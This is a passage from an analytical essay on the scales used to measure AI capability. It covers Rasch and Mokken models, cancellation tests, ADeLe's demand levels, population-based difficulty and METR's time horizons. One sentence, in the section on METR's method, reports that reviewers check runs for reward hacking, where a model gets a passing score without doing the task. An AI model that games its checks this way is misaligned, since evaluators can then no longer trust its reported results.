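Most test data do not have one slope for all tasks. A common extension of the Rasch model therefore gives each task its own discrimination:

log-odds of success = slope × (capability − difficulty)

The curves of two tasks can now cross. For example, one task might have a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0, and another a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 1. An agent of capability 0 solves the first 50% of the time and the second 12% of the time. An agent of capability 3 solves the first 82% of the time and the second 98% of the time. The first task is easier for the weak agent and harder for the strong one, which violates single cancellation, so no additive scale fits. The log-odds gap between two agents also depends on the task.

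Response data can still give some information about intervals when tasks differ in slope. If model C leads model B in capability by twice as much as B leads model A, the gap in log-odds between C and B is twice the gap between B and A on every task. This depends entirely on every task having a logistic curve. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index makes the same assumption about whole benchmarks.

Response data still leave much freedom in choosing the capability scale. In *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (1974), Frederic Lord found that harder questions tended to have steeper slopes in each of six sets of test data. He called this an "unpleasant situation" and found that a suitable transformation of the ability scale removes it. A slope is a number of logits per unit of capability, so stretching the axis makes slopes gentler. If easy tasks have slopes of 1 and hard tasks have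 slopes of 2, stretching the upper part of the axis to twice its length makes the slopes roughly equal. Agents and tasks move together, so every predicted success rate stays the same, although the curves are no longer exactly logistic.

The stretch changes the measured rate of progress. If a series of models gained one unit a year on the old scale, first among the easy tasks and then among the hard ones, its progress on the new scale doubled in speed when it reached the hard tasks. The responses support both scales equally well. Insisting on logistic curves gives a reason to keep the old scale, while insisting on equal slopes gives a reason to adopt the new one.

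Mokken scaling, which Robert Mokken set out in 1971 for political research, is a more cautious method that ranks agents without measuring the distances between them. It assumes only that an agent's chance of success on a task never falls as its capability rises. A stricter version also ranks the tasks, by assuming that the curves of success against capability for different tasks never cross. One can check the order of the tasks by looking for curves that do cross.

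Roskam, van den Wollenberg and Jansen call Mokken's scale an "unfruitful compromise". They argue that non-crossing curves are not enough to infer people's order independently of the questions chosen, and that only the Rasch model allows this. The objection matters most when agents attempt different tasks. If two models attempt the same tasks, the more capable one has the higher expected score under Mokken's assumptions. But if one model scores higher on an easier set, the order of the difficulties isn't enough to work out how much of its lead comes from the easier tasks.

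### Michell's objection

Advocates of the Rasch model usually treat a good fit as evidence of measurement. Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, replies that such models assume that ability is quantitative, when this should be tested. He checked what six textbooks on these models say about a model that fails to fit. They suggest that the test may involve more than one ability, or that the questions may differ in slope. None mentions that the ability may have an order but no quantitative structure.

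Test makers also tend to discard questions that fit badly, which makes a good fit less informative. Michell cites cases where the data fit although the researchers had built only an order into the questions. In one, he arranged attitude statements in order of meaning, and people's responses fitted a model of this type almost perfectly. In others, the questions came from Jean Piaget's theory of child development, which describes stages without quantities, and the responses fitted the Rasch model.

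Michell's best-known argument concerns error. An agent of capability 4 whose performance never varied would solve every task of difficulty 2 and fail every task of difficulty 6. Its results would be the same if those difficulties were 3.9 and 40, so they show only order. If its performance instead varied as the Rasch model supposes, it would solve 88% of the first tasks and 12% of the second, which would place both sets two logits from the agent. All the information about distance comes from the assumed shape of the variation, which Michell calls the part of the model that psychometricians know least about. In most sciences, removing error improves a measurement, but here it removes the information needed to define a unit. He defended this "Rasch paradox" again in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics* (2014), against the psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma's view that there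 is no real paradox.

Part of the answer is that error in estimating the success rate is different from random variation in the agent's performance. Giving an agent ten thousand tasks instead of ten reduces the first kind of error and improves the measurement. The paradox arises only when the agent's performance stops varying. Conjoint measurement needs an outcome that comes in degrees, and a success rate comes in degrees only if the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at a given level of difficulty. Without that variation, an evaluator would need some other graded outcome.

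This does not answer Michell's complaint that nobody knows the shape of the variation. Suppose a developer makes a model more consistent without changing the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Its capability stays at 4, but its slope rises from 1 to 2. It now solves 98% of tasks of difficulty 2, up from 88%, and 2% of tasks of difficulty 6, down from 12%. A Rasch analysis would put its capability at 6 using only the easier tasks and at 2 using only the harder ones. If the data include both kinds of task, the new version ranks above the old one on the easier tasks and below it on the harder ones, which violates single cancellation. The assumption about variation is therefore testable, provided the tasks cover a wide enough range.

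Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh objected that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation, so psychometricians have done nothing unusual by testing for quantity only as part of a larger model. Michell answered that cancellation conditions isolate exactly the predictions that depend on quantity and not just on order, and that psychometricians could have been testing them for decades. Borsboom and Zand Scholten (2008), in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics*, concede that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically produce a conjoint measurement scale, but maintain that it could in principle. Michell also accepts that test performances would reveal more than order if the cancellation conditions held, so the remaining disagreement is about whether they hold in real data.

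### Cancellation tests on real data

Perline and colleagues ran such tests on two data sets. The first was a set of parole records for 490 released convicts. The "tasks" were nine facts about each person that the US Board of Parole scored as favourable or unfavourable, and the "capability" was a supposed tendency to complete parole without a violation. The second data set came from Rasch, who had given 1,094 Danish army recruits a 16-question intelligence test.

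A person answers each question only once, so nobody can observe that person's success rate on it directly. Perline and colleagues grouped people with the same total score and used each group's success rate. They then checked every combination of three groups and three questions for violations of double cancellation. For the recruits, they used Rasch's seven sets of pooled questions. They also used a program to search for the increasing transformation that brought the success rates closest to being additive. The program's "stress" measures the remaining misfit and is zero for a perfectly additive table.

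| | Parole records | Danish recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Testable combinations | 2,916 | 5,586 |
| Violations of double cancellation | 690 (24%) | 625 (11%) |
| Stress | 27.1% | 9.5% |

In the parole records, even which of two facts is "harder" can depend on the group. Among people with two favourable facts, 64% had no history of using opiates or barbiturates, and 21% had been at least 18 when first committed. Among people with six, the figures were 78% and 97%. The usual overall test of fit to the Rasch model did not detect this, and Perline and colleagues described the fit as "really too good". In a separate check, the difficulties of six of the nine facts changed significantly from one group to another. A good overall fit is therefore weak evidence for an additive unit.

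Violations make up 11% of the combinations for the recruits, compared with 24% for the parole records. Perline and colleagues take the 11% as support for Rasch's view that the model describes the recruits' data well. For comparison, they cite an experiment on loudness in which 0.2% to 2.6% of the combinations were violations. Both results can also be compared with tables in which only the order within rows and columns is guaranteed. There are 42 ways to rank the nine cells of a three-by-three table so that every row and column is in order. Double cancellation is testable in 22 of them and fails in 6 of those 22, or 27%. The parole records do only slightly better than this and the recruits do much better, although the comparison is rough because the combinations in a real table overlap.

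Many violations may also be due to sampling error. One involves recruits with total scores of 7, 10 and 12. The first group solved 70% of a medium pair of questions, more than the 59% that the second group solved of a harder pair. The second group solved 96% of an easy pair, more than the 95% that the third group solved of the medium pair. If difficulty is additive, the first group should then have done at least as well on the easy pair as the third did on the hard pair, but the first group solved 86% and the third 87%. With 82 recruits in the first group, its 86% has a standard error of nearly three points, yet this one-point violation counts the same as a violation of thirty points.

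The strongest evidence for the Rasch model came from the program that searched for a transformation. The program allowed any increasing curve, yet its estimates of capability and difficulty were almost linearly related to the Rasch estimates, with correlations between 0.985 and 0.997. Perline and colleagues also checked whether capability and difficulty had a common unit. If they do, the same factor should convert both from Rasch units to the program's units. The factors were 0.93 and 0.92 for the recruits, and 0.86 and 0.72 for the parole records. For the recruits at least, log-odds were close to the best additive scale available. The choice between differences and ratios remains, because the program searched only for sums.

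The psychologist Norman Cliff wrote in 1993 that the case for interval scales from test data was "not compelling because of the amount of error involved" (quoted in *Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?*). Later methods take this error into account. George Karabatsos developed a Bayesian method that estimates success rates while requiring their order to satisfy the cancellation conditions. If the observed rates differ from these estimates by more than chance can explain, the conditions are in doubt. Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved the method, tried it on simulated data and then applied it to a reading test whose designers intended it to have equal intervals.

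*Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* uses simulation to estimate how many violations would appear by chance if the Rasch model were true. Researchers can compare the observed number of violations with this baseline, which Perline and colleagues lacked. The simulated tests have 250 or 1,000 test-takers because samples of that size are common in education and psychology.

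In an earlier dissertation with the same title as his article, Domingue (2012) found that fitting the Rasch model to certain data that violate it squeezes the estimates together at the low end of the scale. However, the distortions had only small effects when he simulated comparisons of schools and of educational programmes. This is somewhat reassuring for averages over many pupils with similar abilities, but less so for AI, where people want to compare a gain near the bottom of the scale with a gain near the top.

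### What a test on AI models would take

Nobody appears to have published a cancellation test on the results of AI models. The usual evidence concerns how tasks rank in difficulty. For example, *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) computes the difficulty of sequence puzzles and reports a Spearman correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and the success of twelve language models. A Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so it would be the same if every difficulty were squared.

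An evaluator can give an AI model the same task thousands of times, with no memory carried over between attempts, and estimate each cell of the table directly. Perline and colleagues had to group people by total score instead, because a person's answers to a repeated question aren't independent. Measuring a two-point gap reliably takes a few thousand attempts per cell, which is feasible for short tasks but expensive for tasks that take hours. If a model always gave the same answer to a task, though, its success rates would all be 0% or 100% and would show only order, as Michell argues.

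The columns should be single tasks, or groups of tasks of almost equal difficulty. Whole benchmarks can fail the test even when the Rasch model fits every task exactly. Suppose half the tasks in one benchmark have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 6, while every task in another has difficulty 3. An AI model with capability 1 scores 37% on the first and 12% on the second. One with capability 5 scores 63% and 88%. The order of the benchmarks reverses, so single cancellation fails.

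## Difficulty from the share of people who succeed

Cancellation tests use only the successes and failures of the agents in the table. Romero and colleagues instead take difficulty from outside the table, using the share of the world's population who would succeed at each task. They start from ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), a set of scales for describing what a question demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

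### ADeLe's eighteen demands

ADeLe rates every question on 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, attention, and modelling other people's minds. Five are fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online) and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Each demand has a rubric with levels from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high) and three example questions per level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has secretly moved may be at level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

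Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, apply the rubrics to all of them. Five of the researchers rated a sample by hand. The agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and their consensus was 0.86, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

To measure a model's capability on one demand, the researchers take the questions at each level on which no other demand has a higher rating. They plot the model's success rate against level, which gives its characteristic curve, and fit a logistic function to it. The model's capability is the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences. For strong models, the curve may not fall to 50% by level 5, where the rubrics stop. The researchers therefore add an artificial point, zero success at level 20, and give it half the total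 weight in the fit, so capabilities above 5 depend partly on that choice.

For their main results, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest (the average of many decision trees) for each of 15 language models, none newer than early 2025, to predict which questions the model would get right. The inputs were the 18 levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. Given one question that the model had solved and one that it had failed, the forest gave the solved question the higher chance of success 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for kinds of task left out of training and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions also reached 84%, but fell to 79% on new tasks. Predictions based on GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 reached 73%.

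So the levels carry information about what is hard for AI models, but perhaps only through their order. A decision tree splits questions by whether a level is above or below some threshold. If levels 0 to 5 became 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, the trees could split the questions the same way and make the same predictions. The supplement to the *Nature* version reports two simpler methods for which the spacing matters: logistic regression, which reached 80%, and a formula based on capability minus demand on each scale, which reached 76%. Their results would support the spacing only if they did better with ADeLe's levels than with stretched ones.

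### The grounds for calling it a ratio scale

Zhou and colleagues designed the levels as a ratio scale, on which 0 means no demand and a question at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3. They justify this mainly by how few people succeed at each level. For knowledge, they matched levels 1 to 5 roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. From statistics on education and how subjects split into specialities, they judged that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l. They used this as a rule of thumb for all 18 scales, so the share of people who succeed should fall tenfold with each level.

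They also explain "twice the demand" by saying that doubling the level should halve the log-odds of success. That can't be right if success follows a logistic curve. An agent with a capability of 4 and a slope of 1 has log-odds of 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4. Under the halving rule, positive log-odds would never reach zero, so the agent's success rate would never fall to 50% and the agent would have no measurable capability.

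In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the objection that any increasing transformation of an ability scale fits the responses equally well. They reply that some quantities connected with cognition, such as time, have a clear scale of their own, and that the levels they use are based on how many people one would have to sample to find someone who succeeds. The number of people is measured on a ratio scale. But if one task takes 100 people on average and another takes 1,000, the second takes ten times as many people, while its level under the rule of thumb is only a third higher, at 4 instead of 3. The count and its logarithm contain the same information, so the reply doesn't settle the choice between ratios and differences that the Rasch model left open.

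The zero is also unsettled. Besides the rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues give a more exact one, under which a level-l question is one that at least one person answers correctly in 95% of samples of 10^l people. For large samples this requires a success rate of about 3/10^l, so level 3 begins at 0.3%. Romero and colleagues describe ADeLe's original levels with a formula that nearly matches this rule:

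L = log_B(√B / p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would succeed, and B is the base, 10 in ADeLe. (The square root of 10 is 3.2, close to the 3 in the sampling rule.) For their own levels they use a simpler formula:

L = −log_B(p)

The two formulas differ by exactly half a level, and the rule of thumb is another half level away.

| Definition, with base 10 | Level if 10% succeed | Level if 1% succeed | Ratio |
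|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, 1 − log p | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| With the square root, ½ − log p | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Without it, −log p | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The two questions are one level apart under every definition, but only the last definition makes one twice as difficult as the other. It also has the most natural zero, a task at which everyone succeeds. Under the definition that uses the square root, such a task is at level 0.5, and level 0 would require a success rate of 316%. Even with the natural zero, a task at level 0 can still demand ability. For example, nearly everyone can recognise a familiar voice, but engineers took decades to build machines that could.

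### From test-takers to the world

Nobody has given a test to a random sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues used five sources with published success rates for each question, and kept only the questions that need no pictures.

| Source | Who answered | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009, an international school test | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011, tests of mathematics and science | pupils in grades 4 and 8 | 300 |
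| ICAR, a public-domain reasoning test | mostly young adults, many of them in the United States | 25 |
| UK Biobank, a health study | British adults in middle and older age | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench, a test set for language models | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

Language models estimated from these samples what percentage of the world's population would answer each question correctly. Each prompt included a description of the sample, the question's text and the share of test-takers who answered it correctly. For instance, one PISA question asks for a man's walking speed given the length of his steps, and 19% of the pupils solved it. The prompt also told the models to take into account age, health, access to education and how much people forget after leaving school.

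Since nobody knows the true success rate for the world's population, Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller extrapolation. They gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample. The fair baseline is to assume that the full sample succeeds at the same rate as the subgroup.

| | ICAR | TIMSS |
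|---|---|---|
| Average error of the language models | 0.030–0.043 | 0.121–0.164 |
| Average error with no adjustment | 0.068 | 0.129 |
| Correlation with the true rates, language models | 0.92–0.98 | 0.53–0.71 |
| Correlation with the true rates, no adjustment | 0.95 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the language models cut the error by a third to a half. On TIMSS, only two of the five models beat making no adjustment, and only slightly. All five models' estimates also track the true rates less well than the subgroup's own results do. The test is easier than the real application, because each subgroup is part of the sample whose results the model has to estimate.

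The errors on TIMSS follow a pattern. Romero and colleagues sorted the countries into two clusters. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.59 with the true rates in the cluster that includes the United States, England and Australia, but only about 0.02 in the cluster that includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues take this as evidence that the method fails predictably as cultural distance from the models' training data grows. Even if they are right, most people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method works best.

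Models differ widely in their estimates of the success rate for the world. On TIMSS, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the pupils' success rates by 9 percentage points on average, and the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. If 60% of pupils answered a question correctly, lowering that rate by 9 points would give 51% for the world, or level 0.3, while lowering it by 44 points would give 16%, or level 0.8.

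A fixed error in the success rate also distorts the levels of hard questions more. An error of 0.03 hardly changes the level of a question that half the world can answer. If the true share is 4%, the same error gives an estimate anywhere from 1% to 7%, which corresponds to levels from 2.0 down to 1.2. Levels 3 and above, which matter most for strong AI models, cover tasks that at most one person in a thousand can do, and school tests provide very little data on those.

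### Unequal bases

If ADeLe's levels worked as intended, the share of people who succeed would fall by a factor of ten with each level, whatever the demand. To check this, Romero and colleagues took the questions on which a given demand had the highest rating of any demand and converted the estimated world success rates to base-10 levels. They averaged these at each rubric level and fitted a straight line through the averages. The base is 10 raised to the slope, so a slope of 1 would confirm a base of 10.

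| Demand | Fitted base | Fall in the share who succeed, level 1 to level 4 | Fit of the line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 33,000-fold | 0.65 |
| Attention | 17 | 5,100-fold | 0.86 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 300-fold | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 130-fold | 0.77 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 4-fold | 0.43 |

An ADeLe level therefore represents very different amounts on different scales. Measured by how few people succeed, gaining one level in attention is about twice as large an advance as gaining three levels in comprehension (1.24 base-10 levels against 0.6). Charts of ADeLe profiles, which plot all 18 capabilities on axes with the same numbering, therefore can't show whether a model is better at one capability than another. If the fitted lines are taken at face value, a model with a capability of 4 succeeds half the time on questions that one person in 41,000 could answer for attention,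 one in 1,400 for knowledge, and one in 21 for comprehension.

Rescaling each demand by its slope would give them all the same unit, but not the same zero. At level 0, the heights of the lines range from −0.55 for volume to 2.55 for atypicality. The height for spatial reasoning is 1.95, which would mean that only 3.5% of people can answer a question with no spatial demand. The corrected levels could be used to compare gains across demands, but not to claim that a model is twice as capable at one demand as at another.

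Each line has at most five points, so the bases are rough. A low base may mean that the steps in the comprehension rubric are small, or that GPT-4o's ratings of comprehension have little to do with what people find hard, in which case changing the base won't help. For modelling minds the slope was negative, which Romero and colleagues attribute to too few questions at high levels. Multiple-choice questions also distort the estimates, because a four-option question that everybody guesses has a success rate of 25%, and so a level of 0.6, however hard it is.

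### When levels add

With the logarithm, unlike with logits, combining tasks that need independent skills adds their levels. If one person in ten has one skill and one in ten has another, and the two are independent, then one person in a hundred has both. At base 10, a task that needs only one of the skills is at level 1, and a task that needs both is at level 2. This is the kind of physical combination that Campbell demanded, and unlike Wright's procedure it discards no results.

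Adding levels is correct only if the skills are independent. If 10% of people have each of two skills, each skill has level 1 and the levels add up to 2. But if half the people with the first skill also have the second, 5% of people can do the combined task, and its level is 1.3. If the same people have both skills, its level is still 1. Zhou and colleagues note that most human capabilities are highly correlated, so adding levels will usually overstate the difficulty of a combined task.

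AI models make this worse, because their skills are correlated differently from people's. Suppose one person in a hundred can read medieval Latin and one in a hundred knows organic chemistry. If the skills were independent, one person in ten thousand would have both, so a question that needs both would be at level 4. But the question may be barely harder for a language model trained on texts about both subjects than one about chemistry alone. The share of people who succeed also depends on what people have had reason to learn, as well as on how demanding the task is. Almost nobody can name the baker in a given village, so that question gets a very high level, although everyone who lives there finds it easy.

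### Levels and log-odds

If capability follows a normal distribution, and everyone solves all tasks up to their own capability and none beyond it, the share of people who succeed at a task gives its difficulty in standard deviations. The table compares this measure with the level and with the log-odds of failure, used instead of success so that all three rise with difficulty.

| Share who succeed | Level (−log₁₀ p) | Logits | Standard deviations |
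|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004 | −4.6 | −2.3 |
| 90% | 0.046 | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 6.9 | 3.1 |

Going from 90% to 99% and going from 1% to 10% are both changes of 2.4 logits, but the first is only 0.04 of a level and the second is a full level. The two scales agree when success is rare, because the odds of success are then almost the same as the success rate, and each level is worth about 2.3 logits. They differ on easy tasks, where everything that more than half of humanity can do fits into the first 0.3 of a level, although some of those tasks may be far harder for machines than others. Someone who cares about reliability could instead take the logarithm of the share who fail, which would make the step from 90% to 99% a full level and the step from 1% to 10% only 0.04 of a level.

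Levels have one advantage over logits, which is that the differences between them stay the same when we add people who fail every task, such as infants. If adding them doubles the population, success rates of 90% and 50% fall to 45% and 25%. Both levels rise by 0.3, so the difference between them stays at 0.26, while the difference in logits falls from 2.2 to 0.9. The zero point moves on both scales, which is another reason to treat levels as an interval scale at best.

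### Which people, and how capable they are

The last column shows that equal steps in level need not be equal steps in capability. If capability is normally distributed, the steps from level 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 are 1.04, 0.76 and 0.63 standard deviations. The steps would be equal if the share of people above a given capability fell exponentially as capability rises, and they would grow if the distribution had a longer tail than that. IQ scores follow the normal distribution by convention, so levels 1, 2 and 3 would be at about 119, 135 and 146 on an IQ scale. We can't tell which distribution is right without already having a scale of capability, which is what the levels are supposed to provide.

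Romero and colleagues defend their choice of reference by comparing it to the metre and the foot. People could define a unit of length as the average foot of the world's population and use it to measure anything, including feet. They argue that the choice of reference matters little once everyone uses the same scale. But a different average foot would change every length by the same factor, whereas a different population changes some difficulties more than others and can even change their order. Suppose 50% of people in one country can answer a question about cricket and 5% can answer one about baseball, and the figures are reversed in another country. The cricket question is a level easier than the baseball question in the first country and a level harder in the second. When the two populations are combined, the easier question is the one that is easier in the larger country. Romero and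 colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour of people in large countries such as India and China can dominate a world average.

Human populations change more slowly than populations of AI models, but people's education does change. If more people learn to program, programming tasks move down the scale, and an unchanged AI model will seem to have become less capable unless evaluators fix the reference population at some date.

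Even with a fixed date, the scale can't show which of two tasks is harder if nobody can do either. With about eight billion people in the world, a task that exactly one of them can do is at level 9.9. If nobody can do it, p is zero and the level is infinite. For the same reason, the scale can't show how far apart two AI models are if both can do everything that people can.

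## Difficulty from the time people take

A scale built on the share of people who succeed barely distinguishes between tasks that every competent person can do. Working time still separates them, because some take a minute and others a week. The best-known measure of AI capability based on working time is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, defined as the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

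### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. A geometric mean treats every doubling of time as an equal step, so the method already uses a logarithmic scale before any AI model attempts a task.

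Nguyen and Fithian (2026) say in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that people usually made about four attempts at each task. METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks, in some cases because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, METR runs the AI model six times on each task and scores every run as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing what the task asks. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

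log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes, and β is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time t doubles. The 50% horizon is the time at which the log-odds are zero, or 2^(α/β) minutes. The 80% horizon is the time at which they are 1.39. If each doubling of task length halves a model's odds of success and its 50% horizon is four hours, its odds are 2 to 1 on two-hour tasks and 4 to 1 on one-hour tasks. Odds of 4 to 1 are a success rate of 80%, so the 80% horizon is one hour.

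The calculation doesn't use the time the AI model takes. METR notes that when AI models complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

The fitted curve is a characteristic curve with log₂ of human time as the difficulty. METR gives each AI model its own β, and therefore its own spread. In a 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry also tried a single β for all models. Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions on tasks left out of the fitting, and the single β did better on 11 of 12 measures. With a single β, the formula is a Rasch model (apart from the size of the unit) whose difficulties come from human times rather than the AI models' responses.

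### The current suite and the latest horizons

METR's current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, up from 170. They come from RE-Bench (machine learning research problems), HCAST (longer software tasks) and SWAA (very short software tasks). When it released the suite, METR (2026) counted 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured human times for only five.

| AI model | METR's 50% horizon |
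|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours |

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's results, gives a doubling time of about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158). METR published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update added tasks much longer than those in the earlier suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

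Longer horizons are much less certain than shorter ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once, so few tasks were left to show where it fails. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, and since May METR has labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Longer horizons are also more sensitive to choices in the analysis. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, but in March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less.

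A two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do everything a professional does in two hours. METR compares its human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, since people with more context would often be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a program that can check the answer. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

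Companies' data on their own work give much shorter horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates for OpenAI's and Google's models with the horizons the companies report from internal use. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These factors are a little over five doublings, or about two years of progress at 129 days per doubling. Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. A constant gap would shift every horizon by the same factor and leave the trend unchanged. His METR-style figures, though, are converted from another index rather than measured directly.

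In some fields, the time people take is a very poor measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time correlates only weakly with AI success at understanding videos, and a similar finding by Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### Minutes or doublings

Times in minutes have a true zero and can be added, but METR's curve uses the logarithm of time, where each step of 1 is a doubling. Going from one hour to two is a step of 1, while going from ten hours to eleven is a step of only 0.14.

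The two Claude models show how much depends on this choice. In minutes, their horizons are 293 and 719.

| Unit | From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 289 | 426 |
| Doublings | 6.2 | 1.3 |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Measured in minutes, the time horizon increased more between those two releases than it had from zero to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the increase was about a fifth of the advance since GPT-4. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 allows anything from 0.1 to 3.8 doublings, even if the figure for Opus 4.5 is exact. But the two rows of the table would differ even with perfect measurements, because they use different units.

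The raw scores cannot settle this either. Gregory Lewis found that models solve about six percentage points more of METR's tasks for each doubling of their time horizon. This is roughly what one would expect, because METR chose tasks that are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of the time people take. If the suite had as many tasks between ten and eleven hours long as between one and two, scores would instead rise linearly with the horizon.

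### Does human time grow exponentially with difficulty?

In August 2026, Lewis argued that exponential growth in time horizons may reflect how people work more than how AI is progressing. On this view, the time someone needs grows exponentially with the gap between a task's difficulty and that person's ability:

log₂(time) = difficulty − ability

Each additional unit of difficulty then doubles the time people take. If an AI model gains the same amount of ability every year, its time horizon grows exponentially, and the doubling is the natural unit.

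Lewis's main evidence is psychometric research on completion times. Completion times for everything from quick reactions to whole untimed tests tend to follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. Psychometricians commonly model these times with a formula like the one above, in which a more able person is faster by a constant factor. Similarly, in METR's data, the spread in different people's times for the same task is roughly proportional to the task's length, and METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's code.

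All this shows that differences between people multiply the time a task takes, but not that difficulty is the logarithm of time. As with the Rasch model, we can exponentiate difficulty and ability, which turns the difference between them into a ratio and leaves the predicted times the same.

Lewis also argues that taking minutes as a literal measure of capability leads to conclusions few people would accept. Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything before it, and a mathematics student would be many orders of magnitude better at mathematics than a child learning the times tables. This counts against reading a horizon in minutes as capability in the everyday sense, but intuitions about "how much better" are vague, and Lewis allows that they may be roughly logarithmic, as hearing is.

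Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty for AI models rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time people take, apart from a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. This offers some independent support for treating each doubling of time as an equal step in difficulty. However, it assumes that equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in difficulty, so the choice of unit now rests on log-odds instead of time.

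Whether an economic measure should count minutes or doublings depends on how much labour comes in tasks of each length. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can take over a 12-hour task saves more than twice as much per task as one that can take over a 5-hour task, which favours minutes. But if tasks of one to two hours account for as many hours of labour as tasks of two to four hours, and so on up the scale, each doubling of the horizon lets models take over the same amount of additional labour, and the measure should count doublings. The minute would be the right unit only if tasks of ten to eleven hours accounted for as much labour as tasks of one to two hours.

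Lewis's productivity figures do not rise in proportion to minutes either. While time horizons grew from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers went from finding a 20% productivity loss with AI to finding a 20% gain, with many caveats. Those studies cover a few groups of programmers, and engineers may need time to learn to use a more capable model.

### Tasks that join end to end

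The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model in 2025 that gives the addition of minutes a direct meaning. It supposes that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the minutes counted in human time. This is called a constant hazard. The success rate then decays like a radioactive element:

probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

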